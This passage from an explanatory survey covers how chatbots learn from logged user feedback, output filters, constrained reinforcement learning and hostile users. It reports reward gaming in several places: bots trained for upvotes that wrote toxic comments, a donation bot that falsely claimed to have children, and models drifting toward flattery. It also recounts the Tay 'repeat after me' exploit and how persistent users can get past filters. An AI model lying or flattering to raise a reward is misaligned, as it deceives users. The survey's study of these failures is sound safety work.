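| KL-control Q | 12.18 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 11.30 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 | 1.49 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Plain batch Q-learning with the dropout minimum | 9.38 | 2.15 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Plain batch Q-learning | 8.70 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

The penalty clearly helped. KL-control bots scored significantly higher than bots trained with the other offline methods, and KL-control Q recovered a little under half of the rating that plain Q-learning had lost. The dropout minimum did little by itself. Without the penalty, the policies kept moving away from the pretrained model throughout training and lost what that model had learned about realistic sentences.

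Batch-constrained Q-learning instead draws several candidate tokens from a reference model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Nothing ties the value estimates to that model, so they drifted and the method picked bad candidates. Its diversity score was high because its replies were close to random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, because Jaques and colleagues had to leave out a possibly important component of the original that doesn't apply to tokens, as they acknowledge.

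Raters preferred the supervised baseline (first row), which had not learned from the log, to every bot that had. The largest gap was in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the log was too small and that the bots converged on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in it. The penalty does little to prevent this. A policy that keeps only the best-scoring half of the reference model's replies, in their original proportions, incurs a penalty of just 0.69.

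The 2020 paper's appendix describes a replication with a stronger baseline. The ranking was similar, with the baseline scoring 18.59, the best KL-control bot 14.67 and plain Q-learning 11.91. But the five trained bots have the same total scores as in the 2019 paper, which used 14,232 exchanges and 90 raters, so the replication appears to be the earlier trial with the baseline's score added.

The trained bots succeeded at what the reward measured, since people laughed more and wrote more cheerfully to the KL-control bots than to the baseline. But people also rated them worse. A reward computed from a log can rise while users' opinion of the chatbot falls, and in this case only a test with people revealed that drop.

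The researchers also trained one bot on each reward separately. They concluded that manual votes were too sparse to optimise well, because people seldom voted even though they were asked to. Their evidence was that the bot trained on votes did not earn more upvotes than the others. However, its total rating of 14.53 was the third highest of eight, behind 15.48 for a bot trained to avoid repetition and 14.60 for one trained to echo the user's words. Each rating had a margin of error of about 2 points.

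The study shows that a team can train a chatbot on real conversations without sending anyone its half-trained replies. None of the rating scales measured harm, and no comparison group talked to a bot that was learning live, so the study gives no estimate of how many unwanted replies this approach prevented.

### Learning from bad replies without repeating them

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, changed the step that causes the overestimation. Their method, ILQL, never takes a maximum over the whole vocabulary during training. It learns a second quantity, the value $V(s)$ of being in a state, using only the tokens that appear in the log. For each of these, it takes the difference $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and minimises

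$$|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, positive and negative differences count equally and $V$ settles at the average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ moves towards the best value in the log. If half the logged tokens are worth 0 and half are worth 1, then $V$ equals $\tau$, so $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.9. The Bellman update uses $V(s')$ in place of the maximum. In the café log, the insult's made-up value of 0.9 would never enter the calculation, because no logged conversation contains the insult.

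The insult could still cause trouble when the chatbot writes a reply, since the program then needs a value for every token. ILQL therefore also lowers the values of tokens that the log doesn't contain, relative to those that it does. It then combines the values with a model $\pi_\beta$ that simply imitates the log:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $1/c$ and the imitation model as the reference. As in the worked example, a $\beta$ of 10 would raise a reply's probability from 0.1% to 96% if the reply were overestimated by 1. The team can change $\beta$ without retraining, so it can lower $\beta$ if a test goes badly.

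Snell and colleagues tested the method on 4 million Reddit comments. The reward came from an automatic toxicity filter, which gave −10 to a toxic comment, −5 to a moderately toxic one and 0 to the rest. The scores were:

| Training method | Average toxicity reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all comments | −3.51 |
| Imitating only non-toxic comments | −0.74 |
| Simpler offline reinforcement learning, with one step of improvement | 0.0 |
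| ILQL | 0.0 |

A score of −0.74 means that the filter flagged between 7% and 15% of the comments, depending on how severe they were. So a model trained only on clean comments still wrote toxic ones, while models trained on toxic comments with low rewards did not. A team that deletes every bad reply from its log also deletes the examples of what to avoid. It may do better to keep those replies, label them accurately and give them low rewards.

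The same filter supplied the reward and scored the results, so the perfect score doesn't show how many comments would have offended a person. The simpler method did equally well, so the score is due to learning from labelled bad examples rather than to ILQL's particular way of estimating values.

Models that Snell and colleagues trained to win upvotes scored −5.00 on toxicity with no measurable spread, so the filter must have rated essentially every comment moderately toxic. Training offline let the researchers discover this without posting the comments, but it didn't stop the upvote reward from teaching the models to write them.

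ILQL's advantage appeared in a longer task, where a program asks questions about a hidden picture and loses points when the other side answers "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.57, against −7.48 for imitating the best dialogues. A version of the Ψ-learning that Jaques and colleagues had used scored −10.05, barely better than the −10.85 for imitating all the dialogues. The other side was a simulation, though, and ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary imitation.

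### Adding replies that the log lacks

Offline training can combine a good opening from one conversation with a good ending from another, but only if the log contains both. Few logged conversations go well when the task is hard for people, such as persuading a sceptic. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds invented conversations to make up for this shortage.

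The researchers began with 1,017 dialogues in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read each finished dialogue and picked three places where the persuader could have said something better. The program chose one of them, inserted the better line, and had a second language model write the rest of the conversation for both sides. Another model estimated the resulting donation. The new dialogues made the dataset five times its original size, and the researchers trained a bot on it with ILQL.

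With this procedure, the chatbot tries out replies in simulated conversations instead of on real users. Its weakness is that the simulated people may not react as real ones would. The researchers found that unmodified language models were too agreeable when playing donors, so they trained one simulator on the real dialogues and a second on the least successful quarter of them, to play difficult donors.

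In tests with simulated donors, the new bot raised $0.85 per conversation, against $0.64 for a bot trained on dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written from scratch. With 15 real people, the figures were $0.57 and $0.52. Each bot had at most 45 conversations with people, so the standard error of that 5-cent difference is about 15 cents. The trial with people therefore doesn't confirm the advantage seen in simulation, though that advantage may be real. The bot did best with unfriendly or sceptical donors, who made up half of those simulated. A similar trial in emotional support had a better result, with helpfulness rated 4.2 out of 5, against 3.4 for the next best bots.

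One of the paper's sample conversations contains an unwanted reply. A person says they have their own children to worry about, and the bot answers that it has children too and is pained to see them suffer. Hong and colleagues present the exchange as an example of adapting to the listener. But the bot has no children, and because the reward counted only the donation, nothing in it discouraged the false claim.

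### Logs of conversations with modern chatbots

The earlier experiments used small models or narrow tasks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* applies offline learning to WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Its method is called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

The researchers first had a language model sort users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 26.5%, users tried again and gave some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. Feedback therefore made up a little over a third of all follow-up messages. At that rate, collecting ten pieces of feedback would take about 28 replies that users answer, compared with 220 replies for ten ratings on BlenderBot 3.

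In the version of the method that uses this feedback, the model uses the user's comment to rewrite the reply they were unhappy with. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. The model also receives a summary of what each user has tended to prefer.

Another model judged the results against ChatGPT's original replies:

| Model | Share of comparisons won |
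|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |

Ten people who compared the two models' replies also preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of cases. But about 14 of the 20 points gained came from rewriting alone, and the users' comments added fewer than 6. Filtering mattered even more. The researchers used reward models, trained on other people's judgements, to discard poor rewrites and low-quality data. When they skipped this step, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

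The logged messages also don't always fit the replies in the training data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had a Llama model from Meta write new replies between them. A user who wrote "add some figures" was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, and the Llama answer that replaced it may already have had figures. A company that logs its own chatbot's conversations wouldn't have this problem. None of the tests measured harmful replies.

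Echo, Tencent's code-completion system, doesn't estimate values. Dong and colleagues use ordinary supervised training, not reinforcement learning, on the code that programmers leave in their files. The system marks the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves elsewhere, and takes whatever is now between the two marks as the correct answer. Because the log always contains the target, extrapolation error doesn't arise in the same way.

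Most of the work went into cleaning the data. One language model cut each answer down to what the programmer had needed at that moment, and another removed samples with faulty code, passwords, personal data or malicious patterns. The main training set had 50,000 samples, equal to less than 2% of the around 2.7 million requests the service handled each day. Programmers outside the company, whose habits were not in the log, also accepted 37.6% of suggestions afterwards, up from 25.0%. A quick hack that a programmer left in the file still counts as a correct answer, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge as a problem.

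Few chatbot users write the reply they wanted. Someone who dislikes the café advice may complain or leave, but neither shows the team what good advice would have been. Training on chatbot logs therefore requires a reward, or a model that predicts a better reply, and either one brings back the errors described above.

### Exposure before and after training

Training from logged conversations doesn't protect the people whose conversations were logged. Jaques and colleagues' hosted bots sent 46,061 replies. If they sent inappropriate replies at the same rate as BlenderBot 3, 1.1%, about 500 of those replies would have been inappropriate. The real number is unknown because nobody rated the log for harm. A team that hosts extra models to get more variety exposes people to more of these replies.

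The released model then has conversations that the log doesn't cover, partly because its own replies lead to them. Suppose the logged café model always suggested looking at the brother's accounts, and users replied with questions about accounts. The new policy first asks how much the user can afford to lose. People answer with debts, divorces and retirement dates, and the log has little evidence about how to respond to these. If each turn has a 5% chance of taking the conversation beyond what the log covers, this will happen in about a quarter of six-turn conversations and nearly two-thirds of twenty-turn ones. A KL penalty keeps the policy's replies near those of the reference model, but it doesn't limit what users write back.

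Tests that reuse logged conversations largely miss this problem. In the RLHI comparison, the model saw a real conversation up to some point and was judged on its next reply, so it never had to continue from its own earlier answers. Jaques and colleagues' raters talked to each bot for at least six turns and could type anything, which is closer to what happens after release. Conversations with the released model will add the missing cases to the next log, but by then users will have already received any unwanted replies.

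## Limiting what the model can say while it learns

*Constrained generation* prevents the program from sending certain replies, whereas a KL penalty only makes unusual replies less likely. The restriction can apply while the model writes or just before the user sees the result. Because it applies whatever the model has learned, it can protect users from a bad update as well as from exploration. But it also blocks some good replies, and the model gets no user feedback on anything it isn't allowed to send.

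### Choosing among prepared replies

Under the tightest restriction, the team approves every reply in advance and the model learns only which one to send. If the café list holds the cautious and flattering replies but not the insult, neither exploration nor a group of pranksters can make the model send the insult. The model can still learn to flatter, because users reward flattery. An approved reply can also be harmful in some conversations. "Go for it!" may be fine for someone taking up painting but harmful to someone about to invest their savings.

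*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes a looser version built for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition for spoken chatbots. At each turn, the system's 22 component models, which included templates, search tools and neural networks, proposed candidate replies. If a candidate had priority, such as the fixed answer to a question about the bot's name, the system sent it. Otherwise, a learned policy picked from the candidates.

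Nobody had vetted all the candidate replies. Some components retrieved old Reddit comments, and when a user named Star Wars as a favourite film, one component returned "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby." The policy had to learn not to choose such lines.

The researchers trained several policies on about 200,000 crowdworker ratings of candidate replies and on more than 5,000 recorded conversations that users had scored from 1 to 5. They then tested fixed policies on Alexa users, so this was periodic updating and not live learning. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) gives the results of three trials:

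| Policy | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule for choosing a component | 2.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Learned directly from users' scores | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Learned in a simulation built from the recordings | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

The best policy's lead in the first trial was statistically significant, but it did not recur. Three other learned policies did no better than the rule. The second and third trials omitted the rule, so they can't confirm that learning helped. The researchers improved the profanity filter only after the first trial, and none of the trials measured harm.

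The policies differed in how much risk they took. The one trained directly on users' scores strongly preferred a template-based component whose generic answers were among the safest available. The one trained in simulation more often chose newspaper text and search results, which could interest the user more but also derail the conversation. Restricting the model to a few choices therefore doesn't determine how cautious it will be.

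A small set of choices makes learning easier. With at most a couple of dozen candidates per turn, a few thousand conversations contain many examples of each component's replies.

### Blocking words and steering the next one

Developers can still block particular words in a chatbot that writes its own text. Before choosing each token, the program sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Blocking a phrase takes slightly more work, because the program must check whether the next token would complete it.

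Suppose the café model has written "Only a" and might continue with "fool", "clown" or "lawyer", which could begin a sensible sentence about contracts. Blocking "fool" makes "lawyer" more likely, but also the other insult, "clown". It also prevents harmless sentences, such as "Don't fool yourself about the risks."

Word lists miss many unsafe replies, not only those that replace a listed word with a synonym. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, gave the chatbot DialoGPT a set of Reddit conversations to continue. A list of unsafe words flagged 0.1% of its replies, while a trained classifier flagged 21.4%. The classifier may have flagged too many, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In another test, someone asked whether the bot would kill a person if nobody could see. DialoGPT replied, "Of course I would," which contains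 no word that belongs on a list of forbidden words.

A classifier can instead steer each token according to the text so far. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built a network with two outputs at every step. One gives the usual probability of each possible next token. The other estimates, for each of those tokens, the probability that the text would remain acceptable if the model wrote it. The program multiplies the two:

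$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{LM}(x_t)\,P_{class}(\text{acceptable})^{\gamma}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the steering. If the classifier gives "fool" a 10% chance of being acceptable, "clown" 20% and "lawyer" 90%, the probabilities become (rounded):

| Next word | No restriction | "Fool" blocked | Steered, $\gamma = 1$ | Steered, $\gamma = 3$ |
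|---|---|---|---|---|
| fool | 60% | 0% | 21% | 0.4% |
| clown | 20% | 50% | 14% | 1.1% |
| lawyer | 20% | 50% | 64% | 98.5% |

Steering reduces both insults without a list, but it doesn't rule out either. Earlier methods were slow because they ran a separate classifier on each candidate token. DIRECTOR's two outputs share most of one network, so it scores the whole vocabulary at once.

Arora and colleagues started from a chatbot with 400 million parameters and gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions to answer. An independently trained classifier judged the replies:

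| Method | Replies judged safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Reranking finished candidates | 74.6% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE, a separate classifier on each token | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 |

Word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation hardly changed, at 0.156 against 0.159. People judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of 150 from the unrestricted model (36%). DIRECTOR did make replies safer, but the classifier rated both models much safer than people did.

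Steering can also use ratings from the chatbot's own users, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels a reply as good or bad. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of training on such labels, using crowdworkers' ratings of a chatbot's replies. The share of good replies rose from 49.3% to 53.7% when a model trained on the labels reranked finished candidates, and to 55.5% with DIRECTOR. However, a classifier trained this way also learns the raters' mistakes, so if users like flattery, it will steer the chatbot towards flattery.

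### Choosing between finished drafts

The program can also let the model write several complete replies, then score each one for safety and send the best. This lets the classifier judge a whole reply instead of an unfinished sentence. But Arora and colleagues point out that this helps only if at least one candidate is acceptable.

Generating several drafts prevents fewer unsafe replies than it would if the drafts were independent. They seldom are, because they come from the same model and answer the same message. In the DIRECTOR experiment, 39.3% of the unrestricted model's replies were unsafe. Just two independent drafts and a perfect classifier should have reduced that to about 15%, but reranking left 25.4%, so the drafts must have resembled one another, the classifier must have made mistakes, or both.

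The least restrictive method lets the model write one reply freely, checks it, and replaces it with a stock reply if it fails the check. The stock reply is always available as a safe option, but it may have nothing to do with what the user asked.

BlenderBot 3 combined several of these measures on its public website. Shuster and colleagues describe how it handled each exchange:

1. Explicit checks looked for certain topics, such as an intention to self-harm or medical questions about covid, and triggered set replies written for them.
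2. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked the user's message. If either flagged it, the bot changed the subject.
3. Otherwise, the model wrote a reply, and the same classifier and list checked it. If either flagged the reply, the bot again changed the subject.
4. If an inappropriate reply still got through, the user could press thumbs-down and report it as rude or inappropriate.

Checking the user's message makes sense because bots tend to follow the user's lead. When Xu and colleagues asked people to provoke chatbots, the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. But the check also stops conversations that could have gone well. If a café user calls his brother an idiot while asking about his savings, the bot might suggest another topic.

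The set replies cover only the topics somebody anticipated. If the self-harm check missed a message about self-harm but the general classifier flagged it, the bot would change the subject when that could be most hurtful.

An estimated 30,800 inappropriate messages from BlenderBot 3 got past this filter. Shuster and colleagues had trained BlenderBot 2 itself to be safe, but they chose a separate filter for BlenderBot 3 because that approach had been safer in their earlier evaluations without making the bot less engaging.

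### A separate filter or safety trained into the model

Those evaluations came from a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to talk naturally to chatbots while trying to get unsafe replies. They collected 5,784 conversations, kept some for testing, and used the rest to train a better safety classifier.

They then compared two ways of protecting a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. A two-stage system ran a classifier on the user's message and the draft reply. If the classifier flagged either, the system asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and proposed one of 1,087 topics, such as paddleboarding. The alternative, called "baked-in" safety, used the classifier only during training. Wherever it flagged a message or reply in the training data, the researchers replaced the reply with a change of subject, so that the model would learn when to change the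 subject itself.

Raters judged each model's answers to 180 adversarial conversations and to 180 toxic Wikipedia comments that nobody had written to trick a chatbot:

| Protection | Safe in adversarial conversations | Safe after toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 67.8% |
| Safety trained in | 78.3% | 100.0% |
| The same classifier used as a filter | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Filter trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 97.8% |

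The gap between 78.3% and 83.9% is only ten replies and could be chance. The gain from the adversarial training data is clearer: 19 replies over the same number of conversations. The best filter still let through ten unsafe replies out of 180. The filtered bot, when asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, said it was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could.

The best filter had little effect on ordinary conversation. It changed the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 4.9% for an older classifier, and people who chose which bot they would rather talk to at length did not clearly prefer the unfiltered one. The wording of the replacement reply also mattered, since people preferred the unprotected model by 60% to 40% over one trained to give a bland apology instead of a new topic.

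A filter also helps with live learning because its rules don't change when the chatbot's weights do. One of Xu and colleagues' smaller experiments shows how easily further training can undo trained-in safety. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on data that included changes of subject, and a classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies. After further training on ordinary, mostly clean conversations, the classifier flagged 13.2%. Mixing changes of subject into the second stage, at three times the normal weight, reduced this to 0.2%. The experiment used imitation, not reinforcement learning, but further training on users' reactions could undo trained-in safety in the same way.

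A fixed filter has the opposite weakness, because the model may learn to produce kinds of replies that weren't in the classifier's training data. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, classifiers trained without adversarial conversations scored about 61 out of 100 on such conversations, while one trained with them scored 80.8. So a team that often updates its chatbot needs to test the filter on each new version's drafts.

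Some researchers object that a filter leaves the underlying model as toxic as before. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024), add that toxicity detectors are biased and that steering individual tokens can make replies incoherent. They trained a small version of BlenderBot using toxicity detectors as the reward, and toxicity fell from 24% to 5%. A filter would still be needed for the remaining 5%, but it would have fewer drafts to block, so the two measures work better together. However, training on detectors' scores can also teach the model their biases.

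### How much harm a filter prevents

Suppose 1% of a model's drafts are unsafe. A filter catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 drafts:

| Draft | Sent | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| All | 9,707 | 293 | 10,000 |

The filter blocks 95 unsafe messages but also causes 198 unnecessary interruptions. About two-thirds of the drafts it blocks are safe, even though it correctly allows 98% of safe drafts, because safe drafts far outnumber unsafe ones. At BlenderBot 3's traffic of roughly 26,000 messages a day, users would receive 13 unsafe messages and 515 mistaken changes of subject daily.

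These numbers depend on what the model is learning. If exploration raises the share of unsafe drafts from 1% to 3%, the filter lets through 15 per 10,000 drafts. If the model also drifts towards unsafe replies that the classifier recognises only 80% of the time, the filter lets through 60. Because the filter removes only a proportion of unsafe drafts, it doesn't cap the number that get past.

A filter also protects less well against persistent users. If it has an independent 5% chance of missing each unsafe draft, someone who provokes 20 such drafts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. People who look for wording that the filter handles badly should succeed more often.

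### Limiting expected harm during training

Instead of only blocking unsafe drafts, a team can train the model to produce fewer of them by adding a limit on harm to the training objective. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives each reply a reward $r$ for being helpful and a separate cost $c$ for being harmful, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le d$$

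The limit $d$ applies to the expected cost, which is the cost averaged over conversations and the replies the policy might give. If $c$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, then $d = 0.01$ allows an average of one unsafe reply in a hundred.

A common method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$. The model trains to raise $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$, and after each round the multiplier changes according to

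$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat{c} - d)\big)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the average cost just measured and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\eta = 10$ and a limit of 1%, a measured rate of 3% raises the multiplier by 0.2, so harm counts for more in the next update. A rate of 0.5% lowers it by 0.05.

In practice, other models usually produce both the helpfulness and harm scores, so the limit applies to predicted harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a method on a chatbot model with only 70 million parameters, using one much larger model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

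Keeping the average below $d$ can still leave some people with frequent unsafe replies. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 users ask ordinary questions and get an unsafe reply 0.5% of the time, while 100 are in a personal crisis and get one 50% of the time. That makes about 99.5 unsafe replies per 10,000, just under a limit of $d = 1\%$.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a widely used setup in which costs can be negative and the limit is zero, so a very harmless reply to one person can offset a harmful reply to another even more directly. The paper notes that the original aim was to keep every possible reply below the limit, but that this is hard to do with neural networks, so researchers commonly limit the average instead.

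The model may also meet the limit only once training has finished. If ten successive versions each send 10,000 messages, and their unsafe rates fall steadily from 5.5% to 1%, the last version meets a 1% limit. But together the ten versions have sent 3,250 unsafe messages, instead of the 1,000 the limit would have allowed. The multiplier rises only after a version has exceeded the limit, so if the team measures the unsafe rate from live conversations, users have already received those replies.

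A new version also isn't necessarily better than the last, because the multiplier can overshoot and make the model alternate between too much harm and too much caution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the method's theoretical guarantee holds only for an average of the policies visited during training, and that a large model's weights can't be averaged this way. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the limit, so the correction doesn't weaken as a multiplier adjusts. This still limits only the expected cost, so it doesn't protect the 100 people in crisis.

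*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee without retraining the model. Each reply gets a harm budget, which shrinks when the model writes text that a cost model rates as risky. The method searches for continuations that stay within the budget, aiming for replies to meet the limit with probability 1 instead of on average. This guarantee depends on the cost model's accuracy. If the cost model rates "put your savings into the café" as harmless, that advice uses none of the budget.

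The multiplier can also help choose between finished drafts. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the program generates $N$ candidates and sends the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Suppose the cautious café reply has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0, and the flattering one has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the flattering reply scores 0.7 and the cautious one 0.6, so the program sends the flattering one. When $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the flattering reply scores less than 0.6, so the program sends the cautious one.

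The method, LARA, calculates a multiplier intended to give the most helpful replies that still meet the limit. The researchers tested it on BeaverTails, a standard set of prompts for safety research, with one model from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. They varied the multiplier and measured average helpfulness and harm. Both models broke the limit when the multiplier was below LARA's value, and met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary when the multiplier was above that value. A larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

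LARA therefore found a good setting for those prompts without changing the models' weights. A team could recalculate the multiplier before releasing each new version, so that the limit doesn't depend on how the latest training round went. But the test measured average cost on a fixed set of prompts, so the setting may not suit people who ask different questions.

### What the model learns from blocked drafts

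Filtering creates a problem for training because the user reacts to a different reply from the one the model wrote. None of the experiments above tested this with reinforcement learning on live users, but the effect can be worked out from the update rule.

Suppose the café model drafts the insult and the filter replaces it with a change of subject. The simplest policy is to drop the exchange from the training data, since no user reacted to the draft. The insult then never receives a penalty. Its probability stays at about 5%, and can rise when the model learns from other replies. In the toy model, a thumbs-down for the cautious reply moves some of that reply's probability to the other two and raises the insult from 5% to 5.5%. The model can keep drafting insults while the filter hides them, and users will receive them if the filter fails or the team removes it. Cursor ran into this distortion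 in practice when it discarded failed tool calls from its training data.

Keeping the exchange can be worse if the program applies the user's reaction to the blocked draft instead of the reply the user saw. If the user likes the question about paddleboarding and presses thumbs-up, the log pairs the insult with a reward of 1, and training doubles the insult's probability to 10%. The opposite error would probably be more common, because most blocked drafts in the filter calculation were safe. When a user asks a sensible question, gets a change of subject and presses thumbs-down, training lowers the probability of the cautious reply that the filter wrongly blocked.

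The program should therefore record the draft, the filter's decision and the message sent. It can then give a blocked draft its own low reward, whatever the user thought of the replacement. A reward of 0 cuts the chance of the insult from 5% to 2%, just as a thumbs-down would, without anyone having to read the insult.

This approach also penalises the 198 safe drafts that the filter wrongly blocked, about two for every unsafe one. If those mistakes fall mainly on certain subjects or ways of speaking, the model learns to avoid those subjects or ways of speaking. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that common hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. A filter trained on such data could teach the chatbot the same association. Having people review a sample of blocked drafts before training would reduce this risk.

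Another option is to train the model to give the stock reply. The closest evidence again comes from Xu and colleagues' imitation experiments with 400-million-parameter models. A classifier flagged 6.8% of the finished model's replies when they removed flagged examples from the training data, but only 0.2% when they replaced the flagged replies with changes of subject. A model trained without examples of how to respond to abuse may copy it. But one version trained on the stock reply also used it in ordinary conversations, where its word overlap with human replies was less than half that of the model trained on cleaned data.

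Steering causes a subtler mismatch, because the program sends words with different probabilities from the model's own. Serban and colleagues corrected for a similar difference between their new policy and the one that had produced the recordings. They multiplied each update by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{reply}\mid\text{conversation})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{reply}\mid\text{conversation})}$$

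In the DIRECTOR example, the model gives "fool" a probability of 60%, but the steered program writes it 21% of the time. Each appearance should therefore count about 2.8 times if the team wants to train the unsteered model. This works only for words that the program sometimes writes. If it blocks "fool" completely, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the log would contain no reactions to weight.

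Even correct penalties apply only to the drafts that the filter catches. Suppose training eliminates all 95 unsafe drafts that the filter would have caught and leaves the other five unchanged. Users still receive five unsafe messages per 10,000 drafts, as before, although the model looks much safer because the filter blocks far less. Users see fewer unsafe messages only if training on the 95 also makes the other five less likely. If users reward those five, they become more common. Testing the model with a classifier that wasn't used to filter or train it can reveal some of these replies, and human reviewers can find others. At the rate in the filter calculation, however, reviewers would have to read about 19,000 sent messages to find ten.

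## Filtering feedback from hostile, careless and mistaken users

An output filter can block bad replies, but it doesn't stop users from teaching the model to write more of them. The usual example is Tay, a bot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American girl, and its website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, claimed that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, before Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

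Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people who had exploited a vulnerability. The public record contains no description of the vulnerability.

Many of Tay's worst tweets came from users who typed "repeat after me" and a sentence, which Tay then posted. Copying a sentence on command requires no learning and doesn't change later replies to other people, as learning would. The public record doesn't show whether Microsoft built in the command or Tay learned it from users.

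Other tweets weren't copies. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." It could have learned this from other users that day or from its original training data. The public record doesn't show that Microsoft trained Tay by reinforcement learning, or that Tay had any reward at all. Tay may have stored and reused users' sentences, or been trained to imitate them. In either case, the bad material came from what users wrote, so filtering their ratings of Tay's replies would not have helped.

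Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can arrive within hours and act together, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning. It is also only one case, and Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, cite this contrast as a reason to expect hostile users to behave differently across services.

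### What BlenderBot 3's users wrote and rated

Meta's BlenderBot 3 left a much better record. Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote to the original report that they train the model in large batches and don't update it online, although the report's title describes an agent that learns continually. Users could rate the chatbot's replies or try to provoke bad ones, but they couldn't change what it wrote to the next person.

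Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. Their automatic rule classed 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) as adversarial, although they call its cut-off relatively arbitrary. Paid raters judged 75% of people's own messages good in standard conversations. In adversarial conversations, they judged 46% good and 23% inappropriate.

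Publicity may have attracted much of the hostility. The users Meta recruited through a small advertising campaign before the launch were far less adversarial than those who came after the press and social media had discussed the bot. Many of the later conversations were about divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. A team that tests its chatbot with a quiet launch may therefore underestimate how many hostile users will come later.

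Only 31% of users rated anything, and their ratings covered about 4.5% of the bot's messages. Xu and colleagues had their paid raters check samples of these messages:

| User's reaction | Raters judged good, all conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Flagged as off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
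| Flagged as nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

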